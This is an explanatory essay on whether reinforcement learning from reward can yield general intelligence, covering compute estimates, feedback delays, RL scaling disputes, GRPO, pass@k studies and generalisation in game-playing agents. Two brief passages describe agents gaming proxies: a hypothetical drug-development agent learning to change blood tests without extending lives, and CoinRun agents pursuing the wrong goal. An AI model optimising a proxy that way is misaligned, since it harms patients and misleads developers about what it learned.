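*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out their environment. Animals already had a world to learn from, but a developer who wanted to repeat their evolution would need to provide one. Leaving out the environment is reasonable for a model that learns from stored text or an Atari game, but evolution needed an environment that would take much more computation to simulate.

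The omission could matter a great deal. If a simple physical simulation took a billion operations a second for each animal, it would need about 300,000 times as much computing as the animal's nervous system. The total would rise to about 3 × 10⁴⁶ operations, which would add another ten years to the extrapolation. For a model as large as a brain, running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same simulation would add only a millionth to the computing needed.

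Ben Dickson expects the training to need much more computation. In TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, he guesses that a simulation would be inaccurate unless it worked at the quantum scale, which is far beyond any computer. He also describes a trade-off over when the simulation should start. If it starts 4 billion years ago, with the first life, it has to run for an enormous time, and nobody knows exactly what the Earth was like then. If it starts 8 million years ago, with our ape-like ancestors, it is much shorter, but its starting state has to include millions of species that had evolved together, because leaving any of them out could change the result.

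The demand for quantum detail seems excessive, because a developer needs only some history that leads to intelligence, not the exact one that led to humans. A commenter on Dickson's article similarly argues that the simulation only has to include what affects the individual. The trade-off between computing and built-in knowledge is a more persuasive argument because it also applies to less ambitious projects. A developer can save computing by building in more at the start, such as a body, senses or prior knowledge, but then has to know what to build in. Dickson regards building things in as cheating on the reward-only approach, which matters for a test of the hypothesis that reward is enough, but much less for someone who just wants the system to work.

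### Waiting for results

More machines can supply more computation, but they can't always make training faster. An agent has to see the results of its current policy before it can improve it, and then it has to try out the improved policy. If the updates depend on each other in this way,

minimum training time = number of successive updates × time until the result of each

no matter how many copies of the agent run at once.

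Filan raised the question of waiting time with Cotra, and her answer was that training needs surprisingly few successive steps. When a model has to learn from 100 million data points, it often works best to process 100,000 at a time, in only 1,000 steps. This is good news if each data point takes a second. It is much less comforting for slow tasks:

| Time until the result is known | Time for 1,000 successive updates |
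|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 month | 83 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

An agent that learns to run businesses by trying month-long projects would need 83 years, even if a million copies each ran a different company. Waiting for results also limits learning in laboratories, where cells take days to grow and a drug trial can take years. It hardly limits learning in software, because a program can test code or check a formal proof in seconds or minutes. A simulator can also run faster than the process it represents, if someone understands that process well enough to write the simulator.

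Developers can shorten the wait by using fewer steps, since 1,000 is only a typical figure. The mathematics run that Thinking Machines Lab used to train a teacher model took 70 steps, which at a month each would be just under six years. Developers can also overlap projects, starting new ones every day and updating the agent daily with whatever has just finished, but the agent would then always be learning from decisions made by a month-old version of itself. If only ten of the updates depend on seeing how the previous improvement turned out, the minimum falls to ten months. Nobody knows how many updates would depend on earlier results in this way for an agent learning to run a business.

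Reward shaping can also shorten the wait for feedback if early results reliably predict the final one. In drug development, an early sign of success, such as a change in a blood test, often fails to predict whether patients will live longer, so an agent trained on it could learn to change blood test results without extending patients' lives.

Tasks have been getting longer. Cotra notes that Atari agents in 2015 discounted the future so heavily that they gave weight only to rewards in the next seven seconds, while the Dota and StarCraft agents of around 2020 gave weight to rewards in the next five to ten minutes. For today's models, METR instead measures the time a human expert would need for a task. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from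 August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubled every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours by the middle of 2027.

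A task that takes people a long time may not take a machine long, however. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so a model may finish sixteen hours of human work much sooner and get its grade immediately. The rapid growth of time horizons is good evidence that month-long programming projects will not require 83 years of training. It is weaker evidence about month-long experiments, which have to wait for chemical reactions or customers' responses. An agent could still avoid most of the wait if skills it learned on fast tasks transferred to slow ones.

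### How language models respond to more RL

Biological estimates give little indication of whether current methods are on course to reach general intelligence. One can look instead at how much language models improve as developers spend more on RL. Ord did this with two charts from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on the AIME, the school mathematics competition, against the amount of computing on a logarithmic scale. One chart covers the computing used for RL training, and the other covers *inference* computing, which the finished model uses to think about each problem.

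With 100 times more inference, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL training, it rises only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL therefore adds about half as much accuracy as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL. Calculating directly from the two endpoints on the RL chart gives a factor of about 4,300, but Ord found support for the higher figure in a later OpenAI chart, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL takes the o1 and o3 models from about 26% to 88%. He also observed that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, could match it using a third as many tokens. This fits the same rule of thumb, by which ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference.

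Ord also compared this with the progress from one GPT generation to the next. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the model before. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

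Developers could at first scale up RL at little extra cost because they were using so little of it. If RL grows from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, the total cost of training rises by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Another millionfold increase in RL would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from cheap increases in RL.

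Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's estimate relies heavily on a handful of points from charts whose original versions had no numbers on the computing axis. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the slope of the lines through such points, because the slope determines an exponent, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one comparison, a newer RL recipe improved more than twice as fast with computing as GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. The comparison used much less computing than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over. If it did, the 10,000-fold requirement would fall to 100-fold and the millionfold one to 1,000-fold.

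Ord argues that most of RL's benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI also disputes how long these costs will last, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. These savings make existing abilities cheaper to use, but they don't show that further RL will produce new ones at a reasonable price.

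Epoch AI also points out that RL has enabled models to complete some tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. Comparing RL with inference can't measure the gains on those tasks. Models have also continued to improve since Ord wrote. The longest time horizon METR has measured rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours within a year. Those figures show no sign of a slowdown, but they don't contradict Ord, who expected some further gains and attributed most of them to longer reasoning.

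Ord connects the poor returns with the small amount of information in a reward. A constant disadvantage can't explain them, however. Suppose that a model's score is a + b log C, where C is the computing spent on training, and that RL gets k times less out of each operation. The score becomes

a + b log(C/k) = a + b log C − b log k

which is a lower line with exactly the same slope. RL would need k times more computing to reach any given score, but a tenfold increase would still bring the same gain as before.

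The line flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, and longer answers could make it grow. When DeepSeek trained its R1 models, their answers grew more or less steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computing (C) grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more computing allows only ten times more updates. The score then rises with log √C, which is half of log C, so the slope is half as steep. This matches what Ord found on the charts, though it relies on the simplifying assumption that progress depends only on the number of updates. If longer answers are the cause, a developer could prevent some of the loss by keeping them short.

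Better data would come from training runs designed to measure the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve,

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where M is the computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. By fitting the curve to the early part of a run, they could predict the rest of one that lasted 100,000 processor-hours. Many design choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some recipes had a higher ceiling than others.

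On such a curve, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times more computing. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of about 0.3, and a factor of 100 to a B of about 0.6, so a modest difference in steepness accounts for the whole dispute over slopes. Extending Ord's straight line to a millionfold increase in computing is also risky, because he assumed that the line was only the middle of an S. The model would reach its ceiling on the AIME long before that, and the chart could no longer show improvement. Further progress would then depend on a better recipe, a better starting model or harder problems, and a curve fitted to mathematics scores can't predict how much any of these would help in another domain.

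## Starting from a model trained on human text

An untrained language model would almost never earn a reward, so developers first train it on human text, which lets it solve some problems before RL begins. Because most of the learning happens in this earlier stage, it is hard to tell how much RL contributes.

### The recipe

Training usually has three stages. Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a mathematics question, such a model may answer it or add a second question, because exam papers often list several in a row. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue the same kind of training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions followed by worked solutions. In the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check.

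DeepSeek's R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company therefore began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied RL. Next it fine-tuned the model on a selection of the model's own best answers mixed with other material, about 800,000 samples in total according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of RL covered all kinds of requests and added rewards from a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

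### Eight answers to one problem

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as a baseline. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the baseline.

Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The model writes eight solutions, which end in 24, 12, 18, 24, 36, 20, 18 and 30. A program gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each solution then gets the weight

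(reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation

which is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.73 for a correct solution and (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. A single update usually combines many such groups, for example 128 questions with eight solutions each.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Weight of each correct solution | Weight of each wrong solution |
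|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure gets a large weight. But if all eight solutions fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

At a pass rate of p, all eight solutions fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% at a pass rate of 1/100 and 99.2% at 1/1,000. A common remedy, presented in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard the uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Every update then provides a learning signal, but generating the discarded answers still takes computing. At a pass rate of 1/1,000, the model has to write about 1,000 answers to produce one mixed group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points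 out that the problems which most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

### New abilities or better odds

If RL can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, it may never add an ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tests whether models can solve problems after RL that they could not solve before. One attempt per problem is not enough to tell, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail on a single try. The paper therefore measures *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

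To see why k matters, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

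Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the problems it rarely solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, as did five of six on the AIME, excluding one ambiguous case. The curves for programming also looked the same, even though a program that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to guess.

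Distillation, by contrast, extended what the base model could solve. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL helps models find good answers more efficiently but doesn't add new ways of reasoning. They left open whether much more RL would change this.

ProRL (2025), a project with several NVIDIA researchers, tried longer training. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced periodically so that the model could keep changing. They argued that the pattern in Yue's results appears mainly in areas such as mathematics, where pretraining was already thorough, and that RL can add a good deal elsewhere.

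Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on this study. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, but in roughly equal numbers. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL had raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. The results also give ProRL's argument some support, since 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics, and on three puzzle tasks the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested.

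RL also seems to reduce coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts, more than other training does. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics data, one by RL and the other by imitation of worked solutions. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the RL copy solved 40.8% and the imitation copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation copy solved 66.9% and the RL copy 55.2%.

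Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the model RL starts from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model had learned to solve and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the base model already solved these in 23.5% of single attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL mainly made existing successes more frequent.

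### Building a shortcut

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure what was in the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can shrink to "a" in two steps. The pretraining data showed only single steps. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step for the harder strings.

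With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved only 17.5% of them and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. During RL, it first became more reliable at single steps, then began to combine them, for example going from "bae" to "a" at once, and then reused these shortcuts on other problems.

A model that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It copied every step in a successful attempt, including those that broke the rules. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common among the failures. Pretraining also mattered, because shortcuts failed to develop when the pretraining data contained enough reductions but rarely several in a row.

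The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, giving it logic circuits to simplify. The model first learned from examples that removed one gate at a time. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely succeeded within 1,024 attempts. Every success after RL used at least one valid shortcut. The model also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which neither the examples nor the training problems had required, and applied this simplification correctly in seven of nine circuits.

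This is good evidence that RL can build a procedure the starting model practically never uses. It is less clear that RL enabled the model to solve problems that had been beyond it in any broader sense, because the token limit made the problems hard. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 problems that fitted within the limit, and with more room to write, it might have solved many of the others by the longer method.

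*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first one. All three learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After the same RL training, two still scored zero, while the third reached 47.6%.

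The third model differed because, according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. That may mean as few as one success in about 21,000 attempts, but GRPO could build on it. One of the two failed models was later given 100 worked examples of combined operations, which raised its score to 6.4%, and RL then raised it to 45.2%. Qu concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether RL creates abilities without saying what the model could do beforehand. The experiments use tiny models and artificial tasks, but this dependence on prior ability follows directly from how GRPO calculates its weights.

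Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could write any proof before RL, and RL only changes the odds. But a large enough change in the odds may amount to a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, for instance through practice on shorter problems, it succeeds about 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RL creates new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve.

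Training time therefore depends mainly on the model's pass rate at the start. RL is fast if the model succeeds once in ten attempts, slow if it succeeds once in 20,000, and hopeless if it succeeds once in a trillion. Pretraining and worked examples raise this rate enough for RL to begin.

### Where the cost went

Starting from text makes the RL stage practical, but someone still has to supply the text and the examples. Dwarkesh Patel compares the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a model. His figure for people is reasonable, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day comes to about 210 million in 18 years. The ratio of tokens to words is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

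By his estimate, counting what people see and hear would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. A better objection is that the model learns far more facts and languages than any person, so some of the extra text goes toward that extra knowledge. But this does not explain why, after pretraining, a model needs so much more data than an educated person to learn each new skill. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

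Teaching a model those skills is expensive. Patel describes job advertisements for people who convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic merger reviews, and consultants who write sample market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. The model also attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

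Larger models would reduce the need for data only a little. If a model's size is already well balanced with its training data, even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of only eight to ten. A network as large as the brain is a more realistic case. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion connections, compared with about 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. With the usual scaling exponent of about 0.34 for parameters, a model 20 times larger would need a quarter to a fifth as much data.

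This estimate depends on the assumption of a balanced model. Developers often train a model on more data than its size calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run. If a model has had ten times the balanced amount, unlimited parameters could replace a factor of about 30 in data, which is still a very small part of the gap.

Patel himself explains why this inefficiency may not matter commercially. As an invented example, suppose a human trainee costs $10,000 to train and performs a task 80,000 times over a career. Training adds 12.5 cents to the cost of each task. If a model costs $10 million to train for the same task but performs it a billion times, training adds one cent. Leaving aside wages and running costs, the model is cheaper per task even though it costs a thousand times as much to train.

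This works only for tasks that come up often in much the same form. If only one company needs a task done, and only 1,000 times, the same training would cost $10,000 per use. Patel accepts that many jobs regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet on higher demand for human software engineers in 2028 than today. He says the AI companies plan to address this by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

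### Results outside games

Whatever its cost, the method works on many tasks unlike games. The FrontierMath scores, for instance, come from difficult mathematics problems, and METR's time horizons come from software tasks.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, measured what RL adds to a strong model in practical work. They used RL to train five separate adapters for an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, each on one set of expert-written tasks, without adding worked solutions.

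| Test | Kind of work | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Changing code in real software projects | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office tasks across several services | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Chartography | Reading values from professional charts | 39.4% | 50.6% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10.4% | 24.2% |

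Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which produces such tasks and built the last two tests, so the company has an interest in these results. The gains are also clear on the first three tests, which outside groups built. But the software adapter made no significant difference on SWE-bench Verified, a similar but older set of coding problems.

Much of the improvement came from doing familiar things more often. On AutomationBench, the original model often acted before looking for the relevant information. In 74.3% of tasks it opened neither the email inbox nor the Slack messages, and RL reduced this to 41.2%. The model surely already knew how to open an inbox. A small amount of well-targeted information could produce this kind of change, which can still determine whether the work is usable.

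These results show that systems trained with RL can do more than play games. They are much weaker evidence of what training on reward alone can achieve, because the NVIDIA model already completed 86.9% of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks before this training began. The rewards also relied on human knowledge, since in four of the five task sets Mehta and Chen used another language model to grade the work against answers or criteria that experts had written. DeepSeek's R1-Zero came closer to a test of reward alone because its training left out the worked examples, but it too started from a pretrained model.

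None of this is evidence against the conjecture in *Reward is enough* either. Developers start from text because it is available and saves an enormous amount of exploration, so their choice doesn't show what RL could achieve without text.

### Learning from experience instead

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called for a shift away from human data to an "Era of Experience". In their proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions and continue to adapt over months or years. They would use world models to predict the effects of their actions.

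Human text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet, so a system must eventually learn from the world. Results in Go are encouraging, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still easily beat a program that had started from human games.

The other argument is that agents should keep learning after release. Today's models do nearly all their learning beforehand, and developers try to anticipate what users will need. An agent that kept learning could pick up one company's habits on the job, as a new employee does, which would help with rare tasks for which special training costs too much. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since founded Core Automation, agrees with Silver and Sutton on this and considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces.

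An agent that learns from its own experience could still start with everything that text can teach it. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then beat professionals, so starting from human play evidently did not limit it to human skill. Starting from nothing would be worthwhile if human habits kept an agent from finding better ones, but outside games the agent would also have to rediscover most of what the text contains, and only as fast as real-world events allow.

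Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, says it wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn reports that it has hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. Three of those four worked on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run the company's RL work. The team's published successes date from its time at DeepMind and are mostly in games.

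Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call training on machine-generated data "a big mistake", and Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

One part of this plan rests on published work. Networks that keep learning tend to forget old knowledge, and they can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Before Oak Lab existed, Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which addresses the loss of learning ability by regularly resetting a network's least useful units. Sutton now says that the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable" as well. That is a much stronger claim, and a system as large and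 efficient as the one Oak Lab has in mind would be a demanding test of it.

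## Whether training on games yields only game players

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm, and its developers took this as a sign that the algorithm was general. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat disagreed. In his 2021 essay for TechTalks, he gives most of the credit for AlphaZero's success to the people who designed it. His argument has three premises:

1. AlphaZero's designers gave it a representation of the board, the legal moves, the rules and a method of searching ahead.
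2. Reward selects among actions that are already possible. It does not create any.
3. A general intelligence has to form its own representations of problems.

Roitblat concludes that RL, which leaves the representations to its designers, cannot produce general intelligence however many games it masters.

### What the designers supplied

Roitblat describes AlphaZero accurately. Its network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move. AlphaZero never had to learn that Go is a game, that players take turns, or that it can't pile up the stones.

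Roitblat sees the same pattern in older claims about general-purpose learning, where he says researchers credited a learning mechanism with results that their own choices had produced. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner studied rats in a box where there was little to do except press the lever, and pigeons turned out to peck a lit disc in a dark box even without a reward. A neural network that learned English past tenses in 1986 encoded sounds in a way that already contained the information it needed.

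AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, but this turned out to be unnecessary. In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented MuZero, which learns a world model and uses that to search ahead instead. The model works with a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes from what it observes. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also achieved the best average scores of its time on 57 Atari games.

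Roitblat also saw no evidence that AlphaZero could learn a board game such as Monopoly or parchisi. Stochastic MuZero, a later version of MuZero, learned backgammon, which, like parchisi, is a race game that depends partly on dice.

MuZero's programmers did not have to supply the rules, but they still had to supply a list of possible moves, a score and a search method. This fixed interface need not be a serious limit, because every agent has one. People, for example, can act only by moving their muscles. How limiting an interface is depends on how much the agent can express through it. AlphaZero can only choose moves on a board, but a language model produces text, which can be a proof, a program, a contract or a chess move. Roitblat's complaint is therefore sound for AlphaZero but much weaker for language models.

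He is less fair to *Reward is enough* when he says it claims that learning starts from a blank slate. DeepMind used the phrase "tabula rasa" for AlphaZero, but the later paper allows for innate knowledge. It gives the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything.

### Selecting actions and creating them

A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Roitblat uses this example to argue that RL only makes some existing actions more likely. The actions themselves have to come from genes in animals and from programmers in AI.

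This is true of elementary actions, but skill consists mostly of combining them. A piano has only 88 keys, yet people still compose new music for it. The first three stones can be placed on an empty Go board in about 47 million ways, and AlphaZero found openings that nobody had taught it. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write any program, so the premise places almost no limit on what such a model could eventually do.

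Learning takes longer because reward can't select a sequence that the agent never tries, which is why the twenty-digit lock is so hard. In the experiments by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, RL produced shortcuts that the model had practically never used, but pretraining had already taught it the individual steps. Evolution produced bats through mutation and recombination, although it took a very long time. Roitblat's premise is thus an argument about training time and doesn't prove that RL can't create new behaviour.

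### Forming representations

Roitblat's last and most demanding premise is that a general agent would have to choose its own goals, representations and methods. He writes that so far people have always reduced the problem to a form that a computer can solve by adjusting parameters. Adding shogi to Go and chess doesn't change this, because the machine still turns board positions into move probabilities.

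"Representation" can mean either an agent's internal encoding of its situation or the way the problem itself is defined. MuZero learns the first kind, its hidden state, without a person designing it. Training never requires the hidden state to reproduce the board, so the network keeps whatever helps it predict rewards, values and moves. Deep RL agents have formed their own representations in this sense since DQN. But DeepMind's researchers defined the problem as a game with a particular list of moves and a particular score, and MuZero could not have recast it as anything else.

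This broader kind of representation was difficult to test in 2021. A language model can now write its own description of an unfamiliar problem, in words, algebra or code, and use it to work on the problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, did so in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact notation for each game's state and rules. In one game, it recorded which screen position operated each control and wrote its plan as a list of changes to numbered mechanisms. When it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for another game, then added programs for combat and for patrolling guards, and checked their predictions against what happened.

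This is strong evidence against the claim that people must always structure the problem. Astra did have help from human text, which contains algebra, programming and many descriptions of games. It adapted these tools to new problems, as an engineer would, rather than inventing them.

### One rich environment

Silver and colleagues argue that narrow environments produce narrow agents, and they don't claim that a Go player is generally intelligent. Most researchers define generalisation as transferring a solution from one problem to another. *Reward is enough* defines it as whatever an agent needs to keep earning reward in a single complex environment. For example, an animal that eats fruit may come across a new tree every day, and it may also get injured or live through a drought. Its life isn't divided into separate, labelled tasks, and it would go hungry if it couldn't apply what it had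 learned from yesterday's tree.

Silver and colleagues argue that some form of intelligence should emerge whatever the details of the environment, just as children develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because children in every culture live in the same physical world and among other people, so they have far more in common with each other than with a Go program.

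A more useful test is whether an agent without a given ability would earn less reward. If an agent can do equally well by memorising what to do, training does not favour generalisation, however complicated the environment looks. Experiments with video games show when memorising is enough.

### When the game changes

DeepMind's original Atari agent had a separate network for each game. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord recalls that DeepMind had hoped training on one game would help with others, but found that it usually hindered learning them. DeepMind therefore had a general method that produced specialized agents. Its Go agent was likewise superhuman at Go but could not have played even tic-tac-toe.

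Even small changes within a game can make an agent play much worse. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a standard RL agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They report that the agent did far worse when they moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, a change a human player would hardly notice. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), Luo, Luo and colleagues describe this brittleness as a general problem, in which agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark fail after minor changes to the environment.

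In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well agents trained on some levels of a game could play new ones. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of the level. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on anywhere from 100 to 16,000 of them and still have new ones for testing. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Larger networks and standard remedies for overfitting, such as randomly altering the images, narrowed the gap.

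The same group then produced Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Scores on the training levels themselves often rose once the set grew large enough, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. The variety may have forced the agents to learn skills that also worked better on familiar levels.

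These results partly support Silver and colleagues, because the agents began to generalise once the environment was varied enough, with no change to the algorithm. But the agents needed ten thousand levels to learn to handle new arrangements of the same objects under the same rules, whereas a person usually understands such a game after one or two levels.

Varied training also helps an agent generalize only across the features that vary. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right during training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the trained agents still jumped over obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the environment had not favoured either goal. A developer who wants an agent to learn the intended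 goal has to notice such coincidences in advance, and a rich environment may contain thousands of them.

### Attempts at general players

The direct way to avoid producing a specialist is to train one network on many games. DeepMind has tried this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

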